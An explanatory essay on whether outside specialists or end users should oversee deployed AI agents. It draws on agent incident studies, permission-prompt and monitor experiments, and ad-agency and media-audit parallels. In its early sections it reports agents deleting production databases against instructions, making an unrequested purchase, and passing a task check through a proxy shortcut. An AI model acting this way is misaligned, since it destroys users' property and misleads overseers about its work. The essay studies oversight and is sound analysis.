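# Should specialist intermediaries or end users oversee deployed AI agents?

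## What overseeing an AI agent requires and what an intermediary changes

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as spending money or changing files, toward a goal someone has set. For example, the owner of a small company that sells garden furniture online might connect an agent to the stock database, the company email and the advertising account, and tell it to keep the best sellers in stock and the advertising within budget. The agent works out the steps itself. It reads the sales figures, orders from a supplier, moves money from one advertisement to another and rewrites a product page. Because the agent carries out these steps instead of just suggesting them, as a chatbot would, the owner often learns of a mistake after it has taken effect.

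Such mistakes are well documented. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 reported incidents in which a deployed AI system failed the people using or encountering it. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. In another, Replit's coding agent deleted a firm's live database, although the user had told it to change nothing.

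Oversight means knowing what a system can do, seeing what it does, being able to change it, and stepping in before harm is done. The furniture company has several options for this. The owner could do it as the end user, the person or business that the agent acts for and that bears the result. So could the vendor, which builds or runs the system. An automated monitor, a second piece of software, can check each action and block the dangerous ones. The owner could also hire an intermediary, an outside specialist who sets up, watches and corrects the automation.

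Early thinking about agents left out the intermediary. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and finds, too late for a refund, that it has bought a plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the company deploying it could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have withheld their credit card. Each can blame the others, and no one in the example is responsible for watching the agent on the user's behalf.

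Specialist intermediaries already oversee older forms of automation. Ad agencies supervise automated systems that buy advertising space. Financial advisers stand between investors and the algorithms that choose investments. Managed service providers, outside companies that run a client's IT under a continuing contract, look after software for firms with few technical staff.

### What the work consists of

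*The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer by Passi and Singh that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, splits oversight into four components. Knowledge is a realistic idea of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. Observation means seeing the agent's intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its finished output. Control means setting limits on which files the agent may open, what it may spend and which actions it may take without a person's approval. Intervention means pausing the agent, redirecting it or rolling back its actions in time. It depends on the other three, since a pause button is little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. In the systems Passi and Singh observed, builders mostly supplied intervention and some control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a readable account of what the agent has done.

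Their fieldwork took place in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. One task used video of fruit flies under a small light that turned on and off. The agent was supposed to compute each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average across the flies. Instead, it used one fly as a proxy for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within tolerance and passed. The team found the shortcut only when it reviewed the agent's steps.

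A second problem was even harder to see. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that passes data between these programming languages can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the code runs without errors and the graph looks fine. The lead researcher could quickly check for problems earlier in the analysis by seeing whether the two lines on the plot alternated, as a walking fly's left and right legs do. This evidence comes from one laboratory, where the agents were taking tests. But the checks that worked there relied on knowledge of flies and how the field measures them, which a general expert in AI agents would not have had. For the furniture company, a similar error might be an advertising report that has the right total but attributes it to the wrong products.

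Reading everything the agents write is not a practical way to oversee them. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a system of five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, when asked to name the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. The user also cannot simply specify everything in advance. The laboratory argued over how much of the method to put in the instructions, because an agent given too little detail fills the gaps with its own assumptions, while a scientist who writes too much has already done a good part of the work.

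Some failures happen too fast for a person to intervene. In one case that Wang and colleagues list, a coding agent running in the programming tool Cursor deleted a production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. No human overseer, hired or not, can reliably catch that while it happens, but narrower permissions and a backup out of the agent's reach would have helped. This fits their main finding that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends heavily on how someone has configured the agent, and that the same model can fail differently under different settings. So part of an intermediary's value, perhaps the larger part, may come from configuring the agent.

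### How well users oversee agents now

The largest body of data on users comes from a vendor, Anthropic. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the counts don't measure how many errors passed without an interruption.

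People did worse in a later experiment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study that hired 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated monitor blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had none of their own code at stake, which probably made them less careful than an owner would be.

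The testers stopped only six commands that the monitor let through, so a person approving commands one by one behind such a monitor adds almost nothing. There is no obvious reason why a hired person doing the same task would add much more. But Anthropic also found that users who approve 97% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. People seem to look more carefully when they are asked about what they want done.

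Skill matters as well, and one independent experiment separates skill in the programming language from experience with AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes delivered a silent defect, an error that the supplied checks did not reveal. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 defects. Beginners in the language fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the pattern weakens the case for treating general experience with agents as a qualification. Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the misses, so confidence was a poor guide too.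 Those who found the defect had spent nearly twice as long on the task.

Overseers may also get worse at the job by doing it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". The argument goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that the more industrial automation does, the less practice its operator gets, even though the operator must still take over in the rare and difficult cases. With AI agents, they argue, people tire of approving, stop thinking through what they approve and gradually lose the skill to judge it. If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident, skimmable summaries that invite still more approval. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older automation and from chatbots. In particular, the paper does not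 show that the training loop occurs.

By the same argument, a specialist who watches advertising agents all day and no longer runs campaigns by hand can also be expected to lose the skill. The remedies are easier for an organisation to apply than for a shop owner. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between tasks, having them regularly do the work without AI, and splitting long monitoring shifts among several people. They also want an overseer who does not benefit when the AI's output is approved, and an intermediary may or may not meet this condition.

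### Specialist or user

The case for specialists is that they have more skill, better tools and broader experience. If an agent goes badly wrong once in twenty months at any one business, its owner has few failures to learn from. A specialist with forty such clients sees two a month, and after each can change the settings at the other thirty-nine. Specialists can also choose better systems, because they can spot differences that an owner comparing headline accuracy could miss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems that were almost equally accurate on their own. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. That difference matters because many deployments still depend mainly on human checking. In a survey of 86 deployed agent systems that the paper also cites, 74% relied primarily on human evaluation.

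Tools are a weaker argument for intermediaries, because a vendor can give them to everyone. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checking the records of agents that operate a computer missed small but consequential errors, and a redesigned display helped twelve participants find errors faster. Using such a display doesn't require a hired expert.

The strongest argument for having users oversee an agent is that they know what it is for. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) records people stepping in because an agent had ignored a price limit on shoes or the city they had named for a weather search. An outsider has more trouble noticing when an agent goes against wishes the user never wrote down. A specialist could watch the furniture company's agent order from the cheaper supplier and see nothing wrong, not knowing that the owner had fallen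 out with that supplier last spring.

Usage data also suggest that knowing the subject matters more than working in software. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which people made around 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Sessions whose user seemed a novice in the subject reached verified success, meaning there was hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or better. The difference by occupation was much smaller, at 30% for users who worked in software and 26% for others. An accountant who knows the reconciliation rules can direct an agent well without being a programmer. However, an AI model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and a session that went smoothly may make its user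 look expert.

Users also bear the loss themselves, which gives them a reason to care. An intermediary adds a third party with its own interests.

### The overseer as another agent to watch

In economics, the principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting an agent to serve the interests of the person it acts for, called the principal, when the principal cannot fully observe it. Jensen and Meckling set out the costs of this problem in 1976, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their scheme to AI. The principal spends money on monitoring, and the agent spends money on bonding, meaning commitments that limit its own room to misbehave. Some loss remains after both because the agent's decisions still differ from those the principal would have made.

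On that account, an artificial agent lacks the classic motive because it has no interests of its own. Problems come instead from information the principal never sees and from incomplete instructions. For example, an agent told to resolve customer complaints quickly may close them unresolved. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) likewise replaces the self-interest of the economic theory with misalignment and gradual drift in behaviour.

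The companies behind an AI agent have their own interests. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, points out that a model's trainer, its host, the application's developer and the user all shape what an agent does. It cites a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. It is doubtful that a vendor that earns money from such recommendations would oversee its own agent well, and an independent specialist could help here.

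But a specialist, unlike the software, can have a motive to act against the client. Cheong and colleagues give familiar human examples: the estate broker who steers a client toward the property with the higher commission, and the financial adviser who sends trades to a brokerage that pays for them. An agent overseer could take a commission from a vendor, or check the logs less often than the contract requires. A conflict of interest is any payment, ownership stake or relationship that gives an overseer a reason to act against the client. In some professions, the law addresses such conflicts mainly through fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the client's interest with loyalty and care.

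Watching for such behaviour is hard because oversight is a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, a survey of credence goods by Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer, describes how sellers can do too little, do more than the client needs, or bill for work never done. When the furniture company has a month with no apparent problems, the owner cannot tell whether the agent made no mistakes, the specialist caught its mistakes, or nobody has noticed them yet.

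A user who hires an overseer for an AI agent must then watch the overseer. Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), traces this problem to the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought guards were as untrustworthy as the people they guarded. Hurwicz contrasts this with Plato's view that it was absurd for guardians to need oversight.

Banking theory offers a partial solution. Diamond (1984), in *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring*, asked why lenders let a bank watch borrowers for them. A single monitor saves many lenders from repeating the same checks or waiting for somebody else to make them, but watching the monitor may cost at least as much as watching the borrowers directly, an objection Martinez-Miera (2025) describes in *Monitoring*. Diamond showed that spreading the bank's business over many borrowers lowers the cost of keeping it honest. *Financial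 Intermediation*, a later and simpler version of the model, adds that the bank must earn some minimum profit to have a reason to monitor properly. By that logic, an overseer who charges very little may have too little reason to do the job well. Diversification is less reassuring with AI agents, because a specialist who installs the same agent with the same settings at forty companies may see all forty installations fail in the same week.

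### An illustrative calculation

A small formula puts the considerations together. All the numbers in it are invented. Let p be the chance of a harmful error in a given month and L the loss if nobody catches it. The user catches such an error with probability qu, the intermediary with probability qi. If the user oversees the agent, the expected monthly loss is pL(1 − qu). If the intermediary does it, the expected loss is pL(1 − qi), plus the fee f, plus c, the cost of the intermediary's conflicts of interest. Subtracting the second from the first leaves:

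gain = pL(qi − qu) − f − c

Suppose the furniture company faces a 5% monthly chance of an error that would cost $40,000, so pL is $2,000. The owner would catch the error 30% of the time, and a specialist charging $500 a month would catch it 70% of the time. The better catch rate is worth $800 a month, which leaves $300 after the fee, so hiring the specialist is worthwhile only if c is below $300. If the specialist earns a commission by steering the company to an agent that costs $350 a month more than an equally good one, the extra cost exceeds that $300 benefit, even if the specialist still catches 70% of errors.

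The formula leaves out the owner's time, and counting it would favour hiring. It also assumes that only one party watches the agent. The result depends heavily on the automated monitor. If software blocked half of the harmful errors before any person saw them, p would fall to 2.5% and the specialist's advantage would be worth $400, less than the fee.

qi is the weakest number because it depends on how many other clients the specialist has. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term oversight saturation for the point at which agents produce more than people can review, and warns that it can set in long before any visible failure. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that oversight gets worse when one operator must watch several agents, vehicles or robots under time pressure, a finding based partly on older automation.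 *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats the number of AI agents one expert can reliably oversee as an open question. The decline in qi in the table below is therefore an assumption, and the fee stays at $500.

| Clients per specialist | Chance of catching an error (qi) | Client's monthly gain before conflicts | Specialist's monthly fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | $300 | $5,000 |
| 20 | 0.6 | $100 | $10,000 |
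| 30 | 0.5 | −$100 | $15,000 |
| 40 | 0.4 | −$300 | $20,000 |

A flat fee creates a conflict of interest by itself, because the specialist's income rises with every client added. Even with no other conflict, the client's gain disappears once qi drops to 0.55. The client would be slow to find out, because an uncaught error occurs on average once in 33 months when qi is 0.4, compared with once in 67 months when it is 0.7. A client could therefore renew the contract twice before the neglect caused a loss.

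A quicker test, which Mitchell and colleagues suggest, is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the overseer catches them. If twenty errors were planted, the attentive specialist would catch fourteen on average and the overstretched one eight, and the results would be available within weeks. However, someone has to devise errors that could pass for real ones, and an owner who could do that without help would have less need of the specialist.

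## Ad agencies that supervise automated ad buying

Agencies that run search advertising used to choose the search terms, set a bid for each one and write the ads. Google's software now does much of this, and agencies increasingly supervise the software. That makes advertising one of the closest existing parallels to hiring a specialist to oversee AI agents. Google's newest ad products arguably are AI agents, since they spend money toward a goal a person sets. However, the main statistical study of agencies covers 2014 to 2017, so it concerns older bidding software.

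### What the advertiser sets and what Google decides

Performance Max, which Google launched in 2022, runs ads on Google Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and other outlets from a single campaign. According to Google's *About Performance Max campaigns*, the advertiser sets a budget and a goal and chooses which customer actions count as conversions, such as a purchase or a request for a quote. The advertiser can also add text, pictures and information about its customers. The software selects who sees an ad, where it appears, what it looks like and how much to bid for the space. It also determines which ads get credit for a sale, so Google both sells the space and reports how well it performed.

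AI Max brings much of this automation to ordinary search campaigns. Google says it shows ads for searches the advertiser never listed, rewrites the ad text to suit each search, and sends people who click to the page on the advertiser's site that it predicts will do best. Advertisers can turn these features off, exclude particular pages or brands, and read reports of the searches and pages the software chose. Digiday's *The Rundown*, a trade-press account of the product's expansion in spring 2026, describes AI Max as a middle ground between manual buying and the full automation of Performance Max.

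Both products can make mistakes that a supervisor could catch. Google warns that an automatically generated video may show a different product from the one on the landing page. It also warns that AI Max's choice of page can clash with the codes an advertiser uses to track clicks, giving the customer an error message. The furniture company could pay for clicks on an ad for a garden bench and send every customer to an error page. An agency that has seen this happen to one client knows to check its other clients' ads.

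### The 2026 change to bidding

Many advertisers steer the software by setting a target. A target CPA (cost per acquisition) is the average amount the advertiser wants to pay for a conversion. A target ROAS (return on ad spend) is the sales value the advertiser wants for each dollar of advertising. In August 2026 Google changed how these targets work in budget-limited campaigns, which could spend more than their daily budgets allow.

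Such campaigns had often beaten their targets. Mike Ryan of Smarter Ecommerce (smec), a firm that manages Google Ads for retailers, found the explanation in a Google slide: when the budget was short, the software lowered its bids to make the money last, which bought cheaper clicks. Since the change, the software bids toward the target even when the budget is short.

Google's notice to advertisers, *Changes to target based bid strategies*, gives the example of a campaign with a target cost of $10 per conversion and an actual cost of $5. From 17 August, the actual cost will move closer to $10 unless the advertiser changes the target. A budget of $10,000 buys 2,000 conversions at $5 each, but only 1,000 at $10. Google's *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* says that the change does not directly increase spending, so the advertiser gets fewer conversions for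 the same money. If each conversion is an order that brings the furniture company $15 before advertising costs, its profit on the campaign falls from $20,000 to $5,000. This is the worst case under Google's example, because the actual cost may stay below the target.

Google argues that the change adds predictability. Search Engine Journal's *Google Clarifies Smart Bidding Update After Advertiser Concerns* (2026) gives an example from the practitioner Aaron Levy, in which a campaign with a $12 target pays $8. If the advertiser doubled the budget, the cost might jump to $16 under the old system but should stay near $12 under the new one. Google's ads liaison, Ginny Marvin, denied that it was telling advertisers to spend more and advised them to make sure their targets matched their goals. The argument is reasonable for advertisers that plan to grow, but those with fixed budgets gain little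 from the added predictability. Kirk Williams, another practitioner, objected that some would prefer the extra efficiency.

The typical effect seems to have been smaller than in Google's example, but fast. *Budget-limited campaigns lost their 20% ROAS surplus in 3 weeks, smec finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the median budget-limited campaign in smec's data had been beating its ROAS target by about 20%, and that this surplus almost disappeared within three weeks. An advertiser with a target of $4 in sales per advertising dollar would go from $4.80 to $4, losing a sixth of its sales at the same spending. But the surplus also disappears when someone raises the target to match past results, which costs the advertiser nothing, so the figure doesn't show how much advertisers lost. Some of the loss was probably real, because *Data On Google Ads August 17 Bidding Update* (Schwartz, 2026) reports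 that smec also found click prices rising in budget-limited campaigns. Ryan interpreted this to mean that cheap clicks had become available to advertisers without budget limits, in which case those advertisers gained part of what the budget-limited ones lost.

### What an attentive agency would have done

Google disclosed the change in June and emailed advertisers about it in early July, so nobody had to discover it. Google then released a tool that showed each affected campaign's recent results, with a button to adopt them as the new target. The advertiser in Google's example could press the button to set its target to $5, enter $7 if it was willing to pay somewhat more for extra volume later, or leave the target at $10.

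Choosing a target takes knowledge of the client's business. In *Google’s August 17 Bidding Change*, Bharadwaj describes a client who wanted to pay between $30 and $50 per conversion and was averaging $35. The account manager had entered the upper limit, $50, as the target, and Marvin advised changing it to $35. But other practitioners had set loose targets on purpose so the software could try new customers, and the gap between target and result looks the same in both cases. An agency therefore has to ask what the client can afford to pay for an order, and a client who knows that could have used Google's tool without an agency.

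The agency has a clearer advantage when there are many campaigns to check. Bharadwaj, who works for Optmyzr, a company that sells software for this job, recommends listing every campaign that hit its budget limit in the past year and ranking them by the money at stake. A campaign that spends $400 a month and pays half its target matters less than one that spends $80,000 with a 20% gap between target and actual cost. Whoever changes a target should record the old one, the new one and the reason. Someone then has to keep reviewing the targets, because a $5 target that suits today's competition may win too few auctions next spring. The old system adjusted for some of that automatically. Google's tool doesn't suggest targets for campaigns with fewer than seven conversions, so it helps the smallest advertisers least, though they also have the least money at stake.

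An agency would also need its own record of results. In the $10 example, Google's report after the change would show a campaign meeting its target. The agency could detect the doubling only by comparing those results with a baseline from before August, ideally one that uses the client's own order book.

That advice appears in the main published critique of the change, Poulain's *Google’s Bidding Change Proves Agentic Advertising Has An Agency Problem*. Poulain, an executive at the agency Goodway Group, concludes that advertisers need independent experts, which is what Goodway sells. The critique is right about Google's conflict of interest. Google runs the marketplace, the bidding software and the measurement, and earns more when advertisers spend more, so advertisers should not expect its software to serve their interests first. Poulain also says that agencies should disclose their incentives,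 and that they cannot claim independence if they pass on the platform's recommendations or earn more when the client spends more.

The last condition is demanding. *From Mad Men to Maths Men* (Decarolis and Rovigatti, 2019), a study of agencies in Google's search auctions, cites an estimate from display advertising that agency fees are about 17% of ad spending. At that rate, an agency earns $1,700 on the $10,000 budget whether the client gets 2,000 conversions or 1,000. If the agency lowers the target to $5, it does extra work for no extra pay. If it instead tells the client to double the budget to get back to 2,000 conversions, its fee rises to $3,400. Some agencies also have an interest in where the money goes, because they resell advertising space to their own clients, a practice called principal media.

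### How agencies lowered Google's prices

An agency can also bid for several advertisers at once, which a single advertiser can't do, however skilled it is. Suppose three companies bid $4, $3 and $1 for one advertising slot. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the first company pays $3. If the first two companies use the same agency, it can withhold the $3 bid or cut it to $1 or less, so that the first company still wins but pays $1.

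Decarolis and Rovigatti, who use this example, describe subtler methods. Two rival brands may each bid on searches for the other's name, which raises the price for both. A shared agency can have each bid only on its own name. It can also divide a search term by postal area or by quarter-hour, so that its clients reach similar customers without bidding against each other. They consider this generally legal if the agency decides on it independently, but illegal if the advertisers agree on it among themselves.

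In the 2021 revision of their paper, Decarolis and Rovigatti tested whether such effects appear in Google's revenue, using data on nearly 40 million keyword auctions in the United States. They linked about 6,000 large advertisers to the search terms they bid on and to their agencies, most of which belonged to one of seven holding groups. They then sorted the search terms into small markets by meaning and by which advertisers competed for them. They measured concentration in each market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of all agencies or groups. The index reaches 10,000 when one of them has the whole market.

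Comparing concentrated markets with others would mislead. If a product becomes fashionable, advertisers may all hire the agency that specialises in it and also bid more, which would make concentration seem to raise Google's revenue. The authors therefore used 21 acquisitions of agencies as an instrument, something that changes concentration and should affect revenue only through that change. A group that buys an agency with clients in hundreds of markets is unlikely to do so because of click prices in one of them, and some sales happen because a founder is about to retire.

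They used the market shares before each deal to calculate how much it should raise the index. If a group with 35% of a market buys an agency with 3.5%, the index rises by 2 × 35 × 3.5, or 245 points. The average rise in the affected markets was also 245 points, and they estimate that it reduced Google's revenue there by 11.3%. Averaged by merger instead of by market, the rise was 120 points and the implied revenue loss was 5.5%.

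The paper attributes the fall to cheaper clicks. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The price estimate is statistically strong, but it implies a drop of only about 3% for the same 245 points, and the estimates for search volume and the number of search terms are too noisy to account for the rest.

It is also unclear whether the money went to advertisers or stayed with the agencies. In a VoxEU column about an earlier version of the study, the authors wrote that their findings could not show which, though they thought it plausible that the agencies kept at least part of the money.

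Clients also have to accept that their agency works for their competitors, since an agency can hold back a rival's bid only if the rival is a client too. In the simple auction this doesn't hurt the second company, because it would have lost anyway. But when an agency divides up a market, someone at the agency, or its software, decides which client gets the Boston searches on Monday morning, and the client who doesn't get them has no easy way to find out. After an acquisition, concentration rose by most of the amount the authors had predicted, which suggests that clients generally stayed even when the new owner also served their rivals. They may have thought the lower prices were worth it, or they may not have known.

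Google has since changed the auctions. The study mentions higher minimum prices, fewer advertising slots and Google's own automated bidding, which competes with the agencies' services, and it treats its estimate as a short-run effect. Performance Max came out five years after the study's data end. When Google's software sets each bid, an agency can't withhold a $3 bid. It can still divide budgets, places and products among its clients, but that is a weaker tool. Some advertisers had also deliberately kept budgets tight to get cheaper conversions, but the 2026 change took away that option.

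### Asking Google for more control

Agencies have also used their influence to ask for better ways to monitor and control the software. Performance Max offered few when it launched. According to PPC Land, retailers spent millions bidding on their own trademarks before Google added controls for branded searches in 2023. Google later added performance reports for each channel and let advertisers block search terms and exclude existing groups of customers.

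In summer 2026 Google began testing two checkboxes that remove a campaign's ads from the Display Network and from search boxes on other companies' websites, known as search partners. Buyers regard much of this space as junk, and PPC Land cites industry research in which ads with search partners returned 37% less than ads on Google's own search pages. The checkboxes give a supervisor more observation and control, in the previous section's terms. Without them, an agency can do little about a bad placement except stop using the product.

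Buyers at three agencies told Digiday that Google's representatives had refused their requests to join the test, while others found the boxes in their accounts without notice (*Google quietly gives ground on PMax controls*). Google said that the test was a pilot with a limited group of advertisers and that it wanted to give them clear visibility and new ways to steer campaigns. It would not say why it had added the feature or when everyone would get it.

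Agencies had wanted such controls since 2022, so their requests alone evidently weren't enough to get them quickly. Digiday points to more recent pressure on Google from the launch of advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026. Granting the agencies' requests may also have become profitable for Google. At the agency PMG, several clients moved money into Performance Max after the earlier reports and controls arrived, raising their spending on it by an average of 10%.

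Agencies also complain that Google tries to bypass them. In Digiday's *Agencies call foul as Google reps play hardball with AI pitches*, agencies in the United States and Britain describe sales staff who contact clients directly, push automated products and suggest that the agency doesn't understand Google Ads. Jordan Brannon of Coalition Technologies said this happened in 10 to 15% of the agency's accounts. Brannon also said Google's staff had urged agencies to include searches for a client's own brand in campaigns meant to find new customers. People who search for a brand by name are often about to buy from it anyway, so including them makes the campaign look more effective than it is, which makes both Google and the agency look better.

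Google replied that its automated tools save advertisers time and improve results, that it works with agencies, and that it reviews specific complaints. More than 100 agencies had sent reports to a campaign against the practice, but these agencies lose money if clients deal with Google directly, and nobody has counted how often the sales staff's advice was worse. One buyer with a large budget conceded that threatening to move a search campaign to Bing would be an empty threat. Another agency executive said that Google treats high spenders far better than low spenders. A small business might therefore hope to gain some bargaining power by using an agency with many clients, but even some agencies that manage tens of millions of pounds a year have complained.

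### Do agencies catch more errors?

An agency's size can get it lower prices and extra checkboxes even if it misses a broken landing page for months. The closest evidence on supervision itself is a side result in Decarolis and Rovigatti, again from the older bidding software. When advertisers that had bid for themselves joined an agency, the number of search terms they used nearly doubled, from about 250 to almost 500, and their average price per click fell from about $4 to $3. Decarolis and Rovigatti put little weight on this because some advertisers may have been overbidding before they joined. Such overbidding complicates a study of market power, but correcting it is what clients hire a specialist to do. Still, the comparison has no control group, and the average price may have fallen partly because the added search terms were cheaper.

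Google could use the August change to run a better test. It could compare budget-limited campaigns that agencies manage with similar ones that advertisers run themselves, and count how many in each group had a suitable target by 17 August. It has published no such comparison. A fair comparison would also have to count unnecessary corrections. According to smec's podcast hosts, some competitors whose campaigns the change did not affect raised their ROAS targets anyway and lost clicks as a result.

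## Ad agencies that audit a platform while selling media themselves

Google announced its bidding change in advance, but an advertiser may never notice a fee a platform adds to the bill. In March 2026 the French advertising group Publicis told clients that it could no longer recommend The Trade Desk, an automated ad-buying platform, because an auditor Publicis had hired objected to the platform's charges. Few clients could have run such an audit alone. But Publicis owns a competing platform, and the large agency groups also resell advertising space to their own clients without saying what they paid for it.

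### The audit and The Trade Desk's reply

The Trade Desk runs a demand-side platform (DSP), software that bids for ad space across many websites and apps. The advertiser pays for the space, a platform fee, and any extras such as audience data. Publicis buys through the platform under a master services agreement, a contract that covers many of its clients.

Publicis hired FirmDecisions, a media auditor in the Ebiquity group, to check The Trade Desk's charges. According to MARKETING-INTERACTIVE's *The Trade Desk denies audit failure as Publicis warns clients against platform*, Publicis reportedly told selected clients in an email that The Trade Desk had applied its platform fee to other charges and billed some clients for tools it had switched on without their authorisation. The email reportedly also said that The Trade Desk had given the auditors too little information to confirm that it passed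 on the cost of ad space and data without a markup, as the contract required.

To illustrate the first two complaints, suppose a contract allows a 15% fee on advertising space only, and a client buys $100,000 of space and $10,000 of data. The fee should be $15,000. If the platform also charges 15% on the data, the fee is $16,500, which is $1,500 too much. If the client never asked for the data, its $10,000 price is also an overcharge, bringing the total to $11,500.

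The Trade Desk said that "any notion that TTD failed an audit is not true". It said the auditors had requested data it could not share without breaching confidentiality agreements with other customers and partners, and that it had offered alternatives, some more detailed than the original request. Its chief executive, Jeff Green, refused to share all its clients' billing details under "ambiguous audit rights", according to Campaign Asia-Pacific's *The Trade Desk says Omnicom audits ‘have not identified any issues’*. Publicis replied that its requests stayed within the agreed scope and that the alternatives did not settle the matter, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Publicis urges clients to avoid The Trade Desk following audit dispute*.

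The confidentiality argument applies mainly to the third complaint. It could explain why the auditors couldn't rule out a markup, and an unverified cost doesn't prove there was one. It is a weaker answer to the claim that the platform charged a fee on a fee, because an auditor could check that from Publicis's own contract and bills. But outsiders have only Publicis's account of the findings, because FirmDecisions declined to comment.

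The Trade Desk's shares fell 7.4% on the day the story broke and more than 5% the next day, Rooprai (2026) reported for Reuters. Omnicom, another agency group, then commissioned its own audit, although its earlier reviews had found no problems. On 12 June Publicis and The Trade Desk announced that they had addressed the differences "identified in the audit" and that Publicis would recommend the platform again. They disclosed no terms and did not say whether anyone had received a refund (Mediaweek, *Publicis resumes Trade Desk recommendations after audit dispute settled*). People familiar with the settlement told Digiday that the two companies had read their contract differently (*The shifting tides behind Publicis and The Trade Desk's détente*, 2026).

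The audit is hard to judge because the public record doesn't show whether Publicis's clients had overpaid, or whether the platform changed its fees or Publicis changed its mind. Publicis may have told its clients more in private. In November The Trade Desk reported a 0.5% fall in revenue, its first since it listed in 2016 (Rijo, 2026, *Trade Desk revenue drops 0.5%, its first decline since its 2016 IPO*). The dispute may have had little to do with the fall, since The Trade Desk also faces strong competition from Amazon.

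### What a single advertiser could have checked

Cost is one reason to leave such an audit to an agency. No client would pay an auditor $50,000 to recover the $1,500 in the example above. An agency with 100 clients in the same position has $150,000 at stake, and one audit of the shared contract can serve them all. Diamond argued that banks save their lenders money in the same way.

Advertisers also get minimal information about fees along the chain between them and the publisher, according to Publicis's *Submission to ACCC* (2021), written for an inquiry by Australia's competition regulator. Publicis had asked several technology companies for more detail and usually received averages at best. It added that smaller advertisers may lack the scale to negotiate good fees with several platforms. Publicis had an interest in saying this, but its claim about fee information fits what one source told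 Digiday, that buyers have to click through to understand add-on fees (*Publicis vs. The Trade Desk isn't really about transparency*).

An advertiser also needs a contractual right to audit the platform. Large advertisers may have it, because many have direct agreements with The Trade Desk. Digiday's *A cynic’s guide to the most transparent dispute in programmatic history* (2026) reports that such agreements bring in more than 60% of the platform's revenue, and that analysts at Needham think 70% of Publicis's brand clients have one. A company the size of the furniture seller probably has only the platform's standard terms.

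Even Publicis had limited bargaining power. Its advice put only about $87 million, or 3%, of The Trade Desk's $2.9 billion revenue at risk, because so many clients had their own contracts. The Trade Desk still refused to provide some of the data. An advertiser acting alone could have taken its money elsewhere, but few could have affected The Trade Desk's share price.

### Publicis's own stake

Publicis has a financial interest in where that money goes. It acquired the data and technology company Epsilon in 2019, according to its annual filing, the *Universal Registration Document 2025*. In an announcement about its product Epsilon Digital, Epsilon says that the research firm IDC named it a leader in a 2023 assessment of demand-side platforms (DSPs). A client who left The Trade Desk on Publicis's advice could therefore have moved to a platform that Publicis owns. There is no public evidence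 that Publicis pushed clients to do so, and its June statement mentioned "other DSP partners".

The Trade Desk also threatens agencies' income through OpenPath, a service that connects advertisers to publishers more directly and leaves fewer companies to take a cut. WPP and Dentsu, two other agency groups, left OpenPath in February 2026, citing unclear fees and ad placements. Digiday reports a widespread view that they were also protecting their margins. One senior industry source disagreed, telling Digiday that the agencies mostly wanted to stay close to their clients. The source said the dispute was no "big deal", since the advertiser chooses the platform.

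Publicis's conflict of interest doesn't make the findings false, because whether the contract permits a fee on data doesn't depend on who asks. The conflict matters more for what Publicis chooses to audit, how strictly it reads an unclear clause and when it settles. Publicis has less reason to hire an auditor for Epsilon than for a rival. It also chose FirmDecisions, and auditors can favour whoever chooses and pays them. The Trade Desk complained that FirmDecisions was not among the best-known firms, though an auditor that specialises in media contracts may be better at finding a misapplied fee.

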